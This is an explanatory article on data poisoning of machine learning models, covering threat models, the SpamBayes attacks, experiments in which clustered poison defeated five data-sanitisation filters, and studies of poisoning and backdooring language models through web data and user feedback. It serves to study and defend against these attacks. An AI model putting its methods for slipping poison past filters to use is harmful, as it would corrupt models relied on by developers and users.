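# Data Poisoning of Machine Learning: Threat Models and Why No Defence Is Thought to Stop Every Attack

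## How training data is poisoned and what a threat model specifies

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine learning model learns. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the model without touching its code. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly defines the attack as a manipulation of training data that makes standard learning procedures optimise an adversary's objective.

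Take a spam filter. An email provider gives its users a button for reporting junk, and once a week it retrains the spam filter on the mail they have received and reported. Anybody with an email account can write to those users, so anybody can write a small part of the training set. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, named this the "contamination assumption" and tested what follows from it on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a raw score:

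$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers that contain the word. The software smooths these scores and combines those of a message's most informative words to classify it as spam, legitimate or unsure. If a word occurs in 100 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 5,000 spam messages, its score is about 0.09. Adding 101 spam messages that contain the word raises the score to about 0.52, even though the software is working as intended. In the experiments of Nelson and colleagues, 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000 damaged the spam filter so much that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on.

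*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) catalogued more than 70 defences for computer vision alone, along with about 45 kinds of attack. Many in the field nonetheless think that no defence stops every attack. The meaning of that claim depends on which attacks count. A threat model specifies this by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the defender has.

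Some related attacks are not data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates poisoning from evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model without changing the model itself. A spammer who misspells words to get past a spam filter is evading it. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, also leave the model unchanged, whereas a poisoned model is wrong for everyone who uses it. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that some researchers also use "poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker rewrites the training procedure and gives the victim a finished, corrupted model. Those attacks are model poisoning. In data poisoning, victims train the model themselves, with their own procedure.

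### Where the data comes from and who could tamper with it

People who build datasets often accept data from strangers, whom ordinary computer security tries to keep out. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) distinguish passive tampering, where someone leaves corrupted material on the web for a crawler to collect, from active tampering, where someone sends it directly to a collector such as a chatbot or a spam filter. Outsiders can reach several steps of the training pipeline, which runs from collecting data to training and fine-tuning a model.

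A large language model learns to produce text from an enormous body of it, which developers collect mostly by crawling the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) accept from earlier work that an adversary can in practice alter web material that goes into training sets. Developers then clean the data. An outsider can seldom interfere with this step, but may know or guess the cleaning rules and write material that passes them. An insider could also poison a dataset by deleting material from it. Fendley and colleagues found that nearly all published attacks on language models insert or replace text, and they call deletion understudied.

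Then a person or program labels the data. The email provider's users label messages with the report button, so many fake accounts could mislabel honest newsletters without writing any emails. In malware detection, by contrast, attackers can submit files to the services that collect suspicious software, as NIST notes, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, pretraining on a huge general corpus and then fine-tuning on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Outside contractors often supply the fine-tuning examples, and an attacker could infiltrate them, though Souly and colleagues caution that researchers know less about how feasible this is than about tampering with the web. Organisations that cannot train a model from scratch may download a pretrained one from a source they cannot verify, or hire an outside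 firm to do all the training. A dishonest firm can tamper with the model by any means, not only through its training data, provided the finished model scores well on the customer's own test data.

Many chatbot providers collect users' votes on answers after release and periodically train on them. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker with no more access than any other user, who can write prompts and vote answers up or down but cannot write the answers. A few hundred interactions could teach a model false claims or insecure coding habits that appeared for all its users, with little change in its general test scores. The experiments used open models with about seven billion parameters and simulated honest feedback, so they show that the attack is possible but not how well it would work against a commercial provider's checks. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*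 (2025) raises a related worry about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Because the ratings come from users "in the wild", a hostile group could tilt the scores towards a political body or an unscientific view.

Any system that retrains on fresh data gives an attacker repeated chances. A spammer, for example, can see how last week's messages fared and adjust this week's. The few real incidents that NIST lists all involved systems of this kind. Federated learning, in which many users' devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server, gives attackers even more control. Goldblum and colleagues point out that each participant completely controls the data, labels and updates on one device, but sees only a small part of the whole training set.

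### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

Cinà and colleagues write poisoning as a problem with two levels. In slightly simplified notation, let $D$ be the clean training data, $D_p$ the attacker's contribution and $\theta$ the model's parameters:

$$\max_{D_p \in \Delta} \; L(V, \theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p, \theta)$$

The right-hand side describes the defender, who unknowingly includes the poison when picking the parameters that best fit the data. The left-hand side describes the attacker, who chooses the poison so that those parameters do badly on $V$, a set of inputs the attacker cares about. The symbol $\Delta$ stands for everything the attacker can do to the data. Solving this exactly is hard because testing each choice of poison requires training a new model, and most published attacks approximate the solution.

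The attacker's goal determines $V$. In an indiscriminate attack, $V$ is ordinary input of all kinds, and the attacker tries to raise the overall error rate. An attack on the email provider might send so much legitimate mail to the junk folder that people switch the spam filter off. A targeted attack aims to cause errors only on chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants a customer never to see a rival's bid, while the rest of the customer's mail arrives as usual. In a backdoor attack, the errors appear only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. A spammer with a working backdoor could get any message through by including the trigger, while the spam filter worked normally on other mail. A backdoor attack demands more of the attacker than other poisoning does, because the attacker has to influence both the training data and the later inputs.

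How easily an attack is detected depends on its goal. Routine accuracy checks usually reveal an indiscriminate attack, as NIST observes, because it does so much damage. A targeted attack or a backdoor can leave average accuracy unchanged, so a defender who checks only the average will miss it.

Published work uses inconsistent names for these goals. NIST classes indiscriminate poisoning as a violation of "availability" and both targeted poisoning and backdoors as violations of "integrity". Nelson and colleagues use "availability" for any attack that gets legitimate mail blocked, even a single message, and "integrity" for attacks that let spam through. Language models need more categories because they can go wrong in many more ways than a classifier, which can only pick the wrong label. Fendley and colleagues therefore add goals for the content of the output, such as making a model insult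 its users.

The attacker with the least control can change only labels. This is called label flipping, and the fake accounts that report honest newsletters are an example. A stronger attacker can add or rewrite whole examples, including their labels. A clean-label attacker falls between the two, because every example it supplies looks correctly labelled to a human. In work on images, this generally means changing a picture too faintly for a person to notice. The attack on SpamBayes arguably counts as clean-label too, since every attack message was spam and entered the training set labelled as spam. The researchers treated this spam-only rule as a handicap, because an attacker who could get messages labelled legitimate might do more damage by getting junk into the inbox. They also let the attacker write only the body of a message, not its headers.

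Attackers differ in how much they know about the training data, the model and how it learns, the inputs it will later receive, and the defence. Researchers call an attacker who knows all of this white-box, and one who can at most send queries and see the answers black-box. Most real cases would fall between the two. In the spam experiments, Nelson and colleagues represent what the attacker knows about the victim's next legitimate message as a list of probabilities, one for each word. An attacker who knows nothing treats every combination of words as equally likely, while one who has read the message gives its words probability one and all others zero. When 300 attack messages were added to a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification 60% of the time.

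### How much the attacker may change

The poisoning budget is how much data the attacker may add or alter. It can be expressed as a share of the training set or as a number of examples. The two are equivalent for a training set of fixed size, but as datasets grow, a fixed share becomes a larger number of examples. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents sufficed both for a model with 600 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and for one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the larger model's. Earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage, for example 0.1%. At the experiments' average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, 0.1% would be roughly 7,000 documents for the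 smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger. That assumption makes larger models look safer, because the attacker must poison more documents as the training set grows, and a defender who relied on it would have been tracking the wrong quantity. Three years earlier, a survey of image classifiers by Cinà and colleagues had classed any budget up to 10% of the training set as "small".

An attacker's share of the data also depends on what one counts. In the SpamBayes attack, 204 attack messages made up 2% of the mailbox but contained between six and seven times as many tokens as the entire original dataset. Nelson and colleagues report this and concede that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect. Some budgets also limit how much the attacker may change each example. Some work on indiscriminate attacks allows large changes to a few examples, while other work allows a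 slight change to every example, and a defence built for one may not address the other.

### Why defenders assume the worst, and what trusted data changes

Much of the literature assumes that the attacker knows more than a real one is likely to know. The 2012 paper *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an early study of attacks on a standard type of classifier, assumes that the attacker knows the victim's exact training data, but notes that this is generally unrealistic. It gives two reasons for the assumption. The first is that an attacker can often collect a substitute dataset from the same source. Cinà and colleagues support this, reporting that attacks developed on a substitute model often work on the real one. The second is that an analysis of the worst case also covers milder ones. A defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who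 knows less, and its safety does not depend on a secret that might leak.

A defence that fails against a fully informed attacker may still stop most of the people who would actually try, and Cinà and colleagues call for testing attacks under assumptions less favourable to the attacker. Fendley and colleagues report that many papers on language models also assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. The significance of a report that an attack broke a defence therefore depends a good deal on what the attacker knew and had access to.

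The threat model also includes the defender's resources. The most valuable is trusted data, meaning training data that the defender has good reason to believe is clean. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many techniques for repairing or inspecting a model after training need a small set of it. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) shows the difference it makes in spam filtering. A provider that is retraining its filter knows which batch of mail is new and can compare it with older mail. The problem is harder when the provider trains for the first time, because any attack messages are scattered among the legitimate ones, with no separate batch to compare.

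Testing against trusted data can miss an attack whose harm doesn't show up in that data, as the SpamBayes study found. Nelson and colleagues tested each incoming message by training a small spam filter with and without it and counting mistakes on 50 messages drawn from the existing mail, which they in effect treated as trusted. Each message from the indiscriminate attack reduced the number of legitimate messages sorted correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. In this small preliminary trial, a cut-off between those two values caught every attack message and flagged nothing else. The method failed against the targeted attack, which affects one message that has not arrived yet, because the existing mail contained nothing like that message.

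That test is a form of data sanitisation, which means removing suspicious examples from a dataset before training on the rest. The rule for choosing what to remove is called a filter (distinct from the spam filter, which is the model under attack). It might measure how far an example lies from the average of its class or from its nearest neighbours, or how badly a trained model fits it. All such rules rely on the assumption that poison must look different from clean data to have any effect.

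In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and plans around it. If a filter removes everything beyond a certain threshold, an adaptive attacker keeps the poison inside that threshold. Attacks designed without knowledge of a defence are a weak test of it, and Cinà and colleagues found adaptive attacks on only a small number of the defences they reviewed.

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated poisoning budget can do more than a stated amount of harm. For the email provider, it might guarantee that a given message will be classified the same way no matter which messages an attacker adds to the training set, up to a limit of 20. The guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't apply if the attacker adds more than 20 messages.

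### How the studied attacks widened

Poisoning research began in computer security, with attacks in 2006 on systems that learn to recognise network worms and in 2008 on spam filters. These early attacks were designed for particular systems, and the spam study included both an indiscriminate attack and a targeted one. In 2012 researchers first posed label flipping as a general optimisation problem, and *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* did the same for whole examples. Targeted attacks and backdoors against image classifiers both date from 2017, and the first of these backdoors used small visible patches on the images as triggers. Clean-label versions followed within about a year. They typically need more poisoned examples, but NIST considers them the more realistic threat because many attackers cannot control the labels. Later work on text used single words, whole sentences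 and even a writing style as triggers. Researchers have since turned to the web-scale corpora used to train language models and to user feedback, where an attacker may control only a tiny share of the data and have no special access.

The table sets out five threat models. The indiscriminate and targeted rows follow the SpamBayes experiments of Nelson and colleagues, and the feedback row follows Hillel and colleagues. The label-flipping and backdoor rows apply those attacks to the same imaginary email provider.

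| Threat model | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows | Budget | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | The text of messages that enter training as spam | Only the language of the victim's mail | 1% of training messages | So much legitimate mail goes astray that users give up on the spam filter |
| Targeted | The text of messages that enter training as spam | Some of the words in one expected message | 300 messages added to 5,000 | That one message goes astray and other mail arrives as usual |
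| Label flipping | Spam reports from fake accounts, but no message text | The mail those accounts receive | A share of all reports | The spam filter's error rate rises across the board |
| Backdoor | Training messages and their labels, and the text of later mail | How the spam filter reads a message | A fixed number of messages | Junk with the trigger reaches the inbox and accuracy on other mail holds |
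| Feedback poisoning of a chatbot | Prompts and votes, but not the answers | What any user can see | A few hundred interactions | The model repeats the planted claim to other users |

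## Experiments that broke five common data filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested the assumption behind data sanitisation, that effective poison must look different from clean data. They chose five filters that cover the usual approaches, designed poison to get past all five, and counted the mistakes made by classifiers trained on the filtered data. Adding 3% poison to a spam classifier's training data raised its error rate from 3% to 24%. The journal version, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022), adds a few more tests. All the models are linear classifiers, and the researchers concede in the journal version that most models in practical use were by then more complicated.

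A linear classifier for email gives every word a weight. It multiplies the number of times each word occurs in a message by that word's weight, adds up the results, and labels the message spam if the total is above zero. Most of the experiments used a support vector machine, which is a standard way of choosing the weights. Write $x_i$ for the word counts of the $i$-th email, $y_i$ for its label (1 for spam, −1 for legitimate), $\theta$ for the weights and $n$ for the number of emails that remain after filtering. Training then finds

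$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\; 1-y_i\,\theta^\top x_i)$$

The averaged sum is the training loss, which measures how badly the weights fit the examples. An email well on the correct side of the boundary adds nothing to it. An email on the wrong side adds more the further it lies from the boundary, without limit, so a few extreme examples can outweigh many ordinary ones. An attacker who controls 3% of the data can therefore add far more than three percentage points of error. Koh and colleagues calculate that if training could minimise the number of mistakes directly, the same attacker could add only about three points, at least on the training set. The other term in the formula, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

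### The rules of the experiment

The attack is indiscriminate, and the attacker sees the clean training set, the training method and the test set. The attacker can add examples equal to 3% of the clean data and choose their labels, which the spammer in the SpamBayes experiments could not do. The defender sees only the combined data and has no trusted data. A filter scores each example by how unusual it is, the defender discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class, and the model trains on the rest.

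Suppose the clean training set holds 1,000 emails and the attacker adds 30. The filter discards the highest-scoring 5% of the resulting 1,030, or about 51 emails, so it could remove all the poison. But every large dataset contains some odd but genuine examples, such as a one-word reply or a forwarded price list, and the attacker only has to make the poison less odd than those. If the 51 discarded emails are all genuine, the model trains on 949 genuine emails and all 30 poisoned ones, and the share of poison rises slightly, from 2.9% to 3.1%.

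The researchers tested each filter separately against the same poison and scored each attack by its result against the filter that limited it most. To score well, an attack therefore had to get past every filter. A real attacker who did not know which filter the defender used would also want an attack that gets past all of them.

### What the filters measure and how they fail

The table gives the five scores. Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages, or centres, of the two classes, $\mu_y$ is the centre of the example's own class, $\theta_0$ stands for the weights a model learns from the unfiltered data, and $P$ projects an example onto a subspace. The defender has to compute all of these from the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

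| What the filter measures | Name in the paper | Score of an example $x$ with label $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the class centre | L2 | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert$ |
| Distance along the line between the centres | Slab | $\lvert(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ |
| Training loss | Loss | $\max(0,\; 1-y\,\theta_0^\top x)$ |
| Distance from a low-dimensional subspace | SVD | $\lVert x-Px\rVert$ |
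| Distance to nearest neighbours | k-NN | Distance from $x$ to its fifth-nearest neighbour |

For emails, the centre of a class is a list of average word counts. The first filter discards an email that repeats one word 500 times because it lies far from that centre. The slab filter measures distance only along the direction that separates average spam from average legitimate mail, on the theory that unusual examples do harm along that direction. The loss filter finds a relevant direction by training a model on all the data, then discards the examples that the model fits worst.

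The subspace filter relies on certain words tending to appear together. Emails that mention an invoice tend to mention payment too, so a fairly accurate summary of a whole mailbox needs far fewer numbers than there are words. The filter finds the patterns that account for most of the data and scores each email by how much of it those patterns leave unexplained. The nearest-neighbour filter discards any example with too few others near it, and makes no assumption about patterns or centres.

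That last filter's failure is the easiest to understand. A single strange email stands out, but each email in a tight group of strange ones has close neighbours, so it looks ordinary however far the group lies from the other emails. Such groups can also get past two of the other filters. If enough near-identical emails share an odd combination of words, that combination may become one of the patterns the subspace filter treats as normal. Fitting a group of similar examples also reduces a model's total loss more than fitting a single stray does, so training shifts the model towards the group. The poisoned emails then end up with a low loss, which can get them past the loss filter.

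Koh and colleagues prove that bunching poisoned examples together does not weaken an attack on a two-class support vector machine. Any weights that an attacker can produce with a varied set of poisoned examples can also be produced with copies of just two, one from each class, and with no more poison in total. The same holds for logistic regression, another common linear classifier. The theorem is idealised because it treats the filter's limits as fixed and allows fractional copies. It also requires that any example lying between two examples of a class that pass the filter would pass too. Deleting exact duplicates would not help the defender much, because near-duplicates work about as well.

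The two filters based on class centres are more stable. A small group of examples cannot move the average of a large class very far, because any example distant enough to do so gets discarded. But a defender who wants to keep 95% of a varied class has to accept examples a long way from its centre, and the attacker can place poison anywhere within that distance. The attacker can also put all the poison in the direction that does most harm, whereas genuine outliers lie in many directions. Koh and colleagues conclude that such filters are better suited to anomalies that arise independently from natural noise than to coordinated examples.

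The influence, KKT and min-max attacks used in the experiments exploited weaknesses in the filters. Each used a different approximation to the search for the most damaging poison that the filters would let through.

### Results on text and images

The experiments used five datasets. Enron contains emails, and IMDB contains film reviews that the model sorts into positive and negative. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and MNIST-1-7 keeps only the ones and sevens. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish that a neural network has converted into lists of numbers.

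| Dataset | Training examples | Features per example | Error after clean training | Error with 3% poison, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| MNIST, ten classes | 60,000 | 784 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | About 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Little change |

The first three results come from the min-max attack and the last two from the influence attack. On Enron, 3% poison is about 124 emails, which raised the number of mistakes on the 1,035 test emails from about 30 to about 245. The other two attacks did somewhat less damage there, with errors of 22.5% (KKT) and 18.3% (influence). A slightly stronger version of the influence attack raised the error on Enron to 13% with only 1% poison.

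On IMDB, the KKT attack raised the error to 27.8%, close to the min-max result, and the influence attack was too slow to run. The ten-class MNIST experiment mainly demonstrated that the method extends beyond two classes. The error there reached 15.2% against the distance-to-centre filter and 13.7% against the loss filter.

None of these attacks required much computing. On two processor cores, the KKT attack took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on Enron. The influence attack took nearly five hours, even with a graphics card.

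Koh and colleagues found that the five filters differed greatly in how much they limited the influence attack. The distance-to-centre filter was essential, because without a limit on distance an attacker can change a linear model almost at will. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points on each dataset where they ran the attack, and the loss filter did the same on Enron. The subspace and nearest-neighbour filters did not make the attack any less effective.

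Older attacks did much worse against the same filters. Koh and colleagues adapted an earlier gradient-based attack so that its poison stayed within the two centre-based limits, but it still could not raise the error on Enron above 10%, because the loss and subspace filters caught many of its scattered examples. The original min-max attack, published by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang in 2017, reached only 10.0% even after some improvements. A label-flipping attack, which changes only labels, was weaker still. In the journal version, it added about two percentage points of error on Enron with 3% poison, even though the defender used only the distance-to-centre filter.

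An error of 10% is still more than three times the clean rate, so the researchers' description of these older attacks as "defeated" needs some care. The 2017 attack was designed to evade both centre-based filters but not the loss filter, which stopped it. When the researchers adapted the attack to the loss filter too, the error rose from 10.0% to 23.7%. A defender who had tested only the 2017 attack would have thought the loss filter far more protective than it was.

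### Attackers who knew less

An attacker is unlikely to have seen the test emails, so the journal version includes an experiment on Enron in which the attacker sees only the clean training data and uses it in place of the test set. The attacks were weaker but still effective. The error fell from 23.7% to 19.0% for the min-max attack, from 22.6% to 16.5% for KKT, and from 18.3% to 10.9% for the influence attack, which had depended most directly on the test data. The attacker still had the victim's exact training set. Koh and colleagues expect that a similar dataset would work nearly as well if it were large enough, but they did not test this.

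Koh and colleagues also tested attacks that assumed the wrong training method. In one experiment, the attacker expected the defender to find the best possible weights, but the defender stopped after a single pass through the data. In another, the defender used the logistic loss, a smoother measure of fit than the one the attacker had planned for. These mistakes did little to help four of the filters. They made the loss filter much more effective, and Koh and colleagues report that it significantly reduced the damage in both experiments.

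The difference follows from what the filters measure. An attacker can check an example's distance from its class centre in advance, because that distance does not depend on the model the defender trains. The example's loss does depend on the trained model, so an attacker who predicts the wrong model may place poison where a loss-based filter will find it. This protects against a badly informed attacker, though the researchers suggest that an attacker could compensate by leaving a wider margin for error.

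### The surprise about regularisation

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation could make poisoning more damaging, even though it keeps a model's weights small and so limits how far any one example can change them. They designed the poison for a defender who used a regularisation strength of $\lambda = 0.09$, then varied the defender's actual value from 0.009 to 0.9. With the distance-to-centre filter, the error on Enron generally rose as regularisation got stronger. That filter does not depend on the trained model, so the defender trained on the same examples each time, and the extra errors came from the training itself.

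The researchers' explanation is that a strongly regularised model has too little freedom to fit both the clean examples and the poison well. When it fits the clean examples badly, it makes more mistakes on new ones. If the attacks had worked through overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training set, stronger regularisation should have weakened them.

The effect of changing the regularisation strength $\lambda$ depended on the attack and the filter. With the weakest regularisation, the influence attack could not raise the error to 10%, while the min-max attack still raised it to 22%. Stronger regularisation could make the loss filter more effective, because the model no longer fitted some of the poison that had previously passed the filter.

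Other evidence suggests, by contrast, that regularisation can weaken attacks. Koh and colleagues note that Demontis and colleagues (2019) found attacks on image recognition more effective when regularisation was weaker, in experiments with no filter and few training examples relative to the number of features. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, argue that researchers who hold $\lambda$ constant are too pessimistic, because a defender can choose $\lambda$ after the data has been poisoned by testing which value works best on a small trusted dataset. In their experiments with logistic regression, choosing $\lambda$ this way weakened the attack.

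Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, extended the work to neural networks and found that the chosen regularisation strength rose with the amount of poison. A fixed value reduced accuracy in the absence of an attack if it was too high, and left the model fragile if it was too low. They discuss the earlier finding but say that the different threat models rule out a direct comparison. For a practical defender, the main difference is that Koh and colleagues did not allow trusted data. Without it, a defender who increases regularisation has no reliable way to tell whether it is helping.

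### Why two image datasets resisted

MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish proved much harder to attack. With 3% poison, the influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from about 1% to 8% and barely affected MNIST-1-7. These results agreed with a 2017 proof by the same three researchers that no attack with a small budget could do much damage to these datasets if the defender used both centre-based filters. The resistance depends on the budget. With 30% poison, an attack from that earlier work had raised the error on MNIST-1-7 by 39 percentage points by shifting the class centres from which the slab filter measures.

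Koh and colleagues guessed that Enron and IMDB were easier to attack because their examples have more features and a straight boundary separates their classes less cleanly. The number of features cannot fully explain the difference, since Dogfish also has more features than training examples.

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the three attacks and a fourth against linear classifiers with 3% poison and no filter, and recorded the worst result for each dataset. The error of a support vector machine rose by 2.4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, by 7.9 on Dogfish and by 31.9 on Enron. MNIST-1-7 held up well even without a filter, so a defender who tested a filter on it and saw good results might credit the filter with protection that really came from the data.

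Two ratios explain much of the pattern, both measured along the direction in which the clean classifier separates the classes. The first is the gap between the two class averages divided by the spread within the classes, which was 6.25 for MNIST-1-7 and 1.18 for Enron. The second is the same gap divided by the width of the region in which the attacker may place poison, which was 0.23 for MNIST-1-7 and about 0.01 for Enron. The region is therefore about four times as wide as the gap for MNIST-1-7 and roughly a hundred times as wide for Enron. Pixel values are bounded, which leaves an attacker little room, while word counts can be very large.

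To support this, Suya and colleagues prove that the error under the best possible attack cannot exceed the clean model's loss plus a term that grows with the poisoning budget and the width of that region. They describe the link between the ratios and the measured damage as a correlation, and leave the question of cause to later work. A dataset's error before poisoning was a poor predictor of the damage. On the Adult benchmark, the clean classifier already got 21.5% of cases wrong, but poisoning added only 3.2 percentage points.

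### How far the results reach

Testing each filter alone seems to leave a serious gap, because a defender can use several at once. Suya and colleagues partly filled it by running the distance-to-centre and slab filters together on Enron. The error still reached 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without any filter. The pair left considerably less room for poison, raising the second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11. Most of the damage remained, perhaps because an attacker can design poison to satisfy both limits. This result doesn't show how well all five filters would work together. A defender who used all five at the 5% setting could lose up to a quarter of the data if each flagged different examples.

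Suya and colleagues list the experiments of Koh and colleagues among earlier evaluations that generated invalid poisoned points. The exact figure of 24% may depend on those points, but the broad finding does not, because Suya and colleagues still found Enron extremely vulnerable in their own tests.

The filters were automatic, and nobody read the emails. The model represents each email as a list of word counts, and a poisoned list need not match any sentence a person would write. A human reader might also notice a wrong label. Koh and colleagues chose this setting because they were interested in datasets too large for people to inspect, but the experiments do not show that the poison would survive even a quick human check, or that an attacker could easily get it into a real mailbox.

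The restriction to linear models is the main limit on applying these results today. The attacker must predict the model that the defender will end up with. This is feasible for a regularised linear classifier because training has a single best solution. A neural network's final state depends partly on its random starting point, so poison that works in one training run may fail in the next. Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on neural networks.

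Developers still often train linear classifiers on features from a large pretrained network. Suya and colleagues tried this with pictures of trucks and ships, and found that the poison did less damage when the features came from a better network. Results from raw word counts may therefore overstate the danger for such systems, provided that nobody has poisoned the pretrained network.

The experiments favoured the defender in one respect. The filter discards 5% of each class whether or not it finds any poison, so it always removes some clean data. An attacker might be able to make it remove the clean examples that the model needs most. Koh and colleagues mention this possibility but did not pursue it, so their error rates reflect only three particular attacks, and a better attack might raise them further.

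## From broken filters to the claim that no defence covers every attack

The view that no defence stops every attack needs more support than three attacks breaking five filters. The first step in the argument comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) observed that the space of possible attacks is "near-limitless". A developer can test a defence against known attacks, but a defence that passes all these tests may still fail against a new attack.

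Suppose a spam filter records only whether each of 5,000 words appears in a message. There are $2^{5000}$ possible messages, a number about 1,500 digits long, and an attacker who can add 30 messages to the training data can choose any combination of them. A defence can stop one attack and miss another. The loss filter, for example, stopped the 2017 attack but not an adapted version of it.

Even if the possible attacks on a filter are endless, there can be a limit to the harm that the worst of them can do, so defence is not necessarily hopeless. Steinhardt and colleagues raised the problem of endless attacks, then calculated such limits without trying every attack. Roughly, they looked for the most damaging example that a given filter would let through, then worked out the harm if all the poison were that bad. The results are approximate, and they assume that the model does about as well on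 new data as on its training data and that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data.

The argument's second step is a prediction in the later paper. Koh and colleagues expected that more sophisticated filters could defeat their three attacks, which they had not designed with those filters in mind, but that attacks made for the new filters might break them in turn. The researchers wrote only "could" and "might", which is weaker than predicting an endless contest that the attacker always wins. They concluded that a defence tested only against basic attacks may give a false sense of security, so it needs testing against attackers who are trying to evade it.

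### Why the researchers doubted some repairs

Koh and colleagues also discussed several ways to build a stronger defence. One is a better filter, based on a model that has learned in detail what clean data looks like. They were sceptical of this approach because, for many natural kinds of data, even a perfect model would not stop an attacker from distorting the averages.

For example, suppose a dataset has 10,000 independent features that each follow a bell curve, with each feature measured in units of its own standard deviation. A typical genuine example then lies about 100 units from the centre ($\sqrt{10{,}000}$), and different examples lie in different directions. A poisoned example at the same distance is just as plausible as a genuine one. If 3% of the data is poison, all at this distance and in one direction, it moves the average by about 3 units, which is a very large error.

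This argument applies to filters that assess each example separately. A method that examines the examples together could detect that too many of them point the same way. Koh and colleagues thought such methods from robust statistics were promising. They singled out a 2018 algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues, which repeatedly removes the examples that pull the model in unusual ways and retrains it, and they suggested attacking it to see how well it held up.

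Another idea is to train several models on different parts of the data, in the hope that some parts are mostly clean. Koh and colleagues saw most such methods as variants of the loss filter and suspected that they would fail in the same way. Their suspicion does not cover all of them. In DPA, for example, models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each answer, and *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) lists DPA among the defences that come with a certificate.

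A third option is to train with an error measure that has an upper limit, so that no single example can have too much influence. Koh and colleagues thought this might help, but it makes training harder, and an attacker could try to steer it towards a poor solution.

These researchers called provable security under a well-defined threat model "the gold standard" and saw plenty of room for progress towards it, so their work does not read as if they thought the problem was insoluble.

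### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that the filters failed and that no defence is safe could mean any of these, from weakest to strongest:

1. Success against known attacks proves little about unknown ones.
2. Attacks beat each of the five filters that Koh and colleagues tested.
3. For every filter, there is some attack that beats it.
4. No defence can limit the harm that attacks do.

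The two papers support the first two claims. Steinhardt and colleagues argued that testing against known attacks is not enough, and the later experiments supported this. In those experiments, attacks defeated the five filters for linear classifiers on some datasets, but not on MNIST-1-7.

Koh and colleagues expected that attacks would exist for better filters too, but they did not say this of every filter. Five failures are weak evidence for a rule about all filters, especially as they chose the five because they were common. The rule is false if taken literally, because a filter that rejects everything lets no poison through, though it leaves nothing to train on. A defender with a large amount of trusted data can also discard the rest, which, as Koh and colleagues say, solves the problem of data poisoning. The rule is interesting only if the filter must keep enough untrusted data to be useful.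 Koh and colleagues described it as an open question whether a small amount of trusted data would be enough to defeat attackers without hurting the model's general performance.

The rule also assumes that the attacker sees the filter before choosing the poison. This fits a spammer who can watch how last week's messages fared. But someone who plants text on a website may have to do so years before a developer decides how to clean the data, so the poison must get past whatever filter the developer chooses. Koh and colleagues came close to this harder task by testing the same poison against all five filters, but they had designed it with those five in mind.

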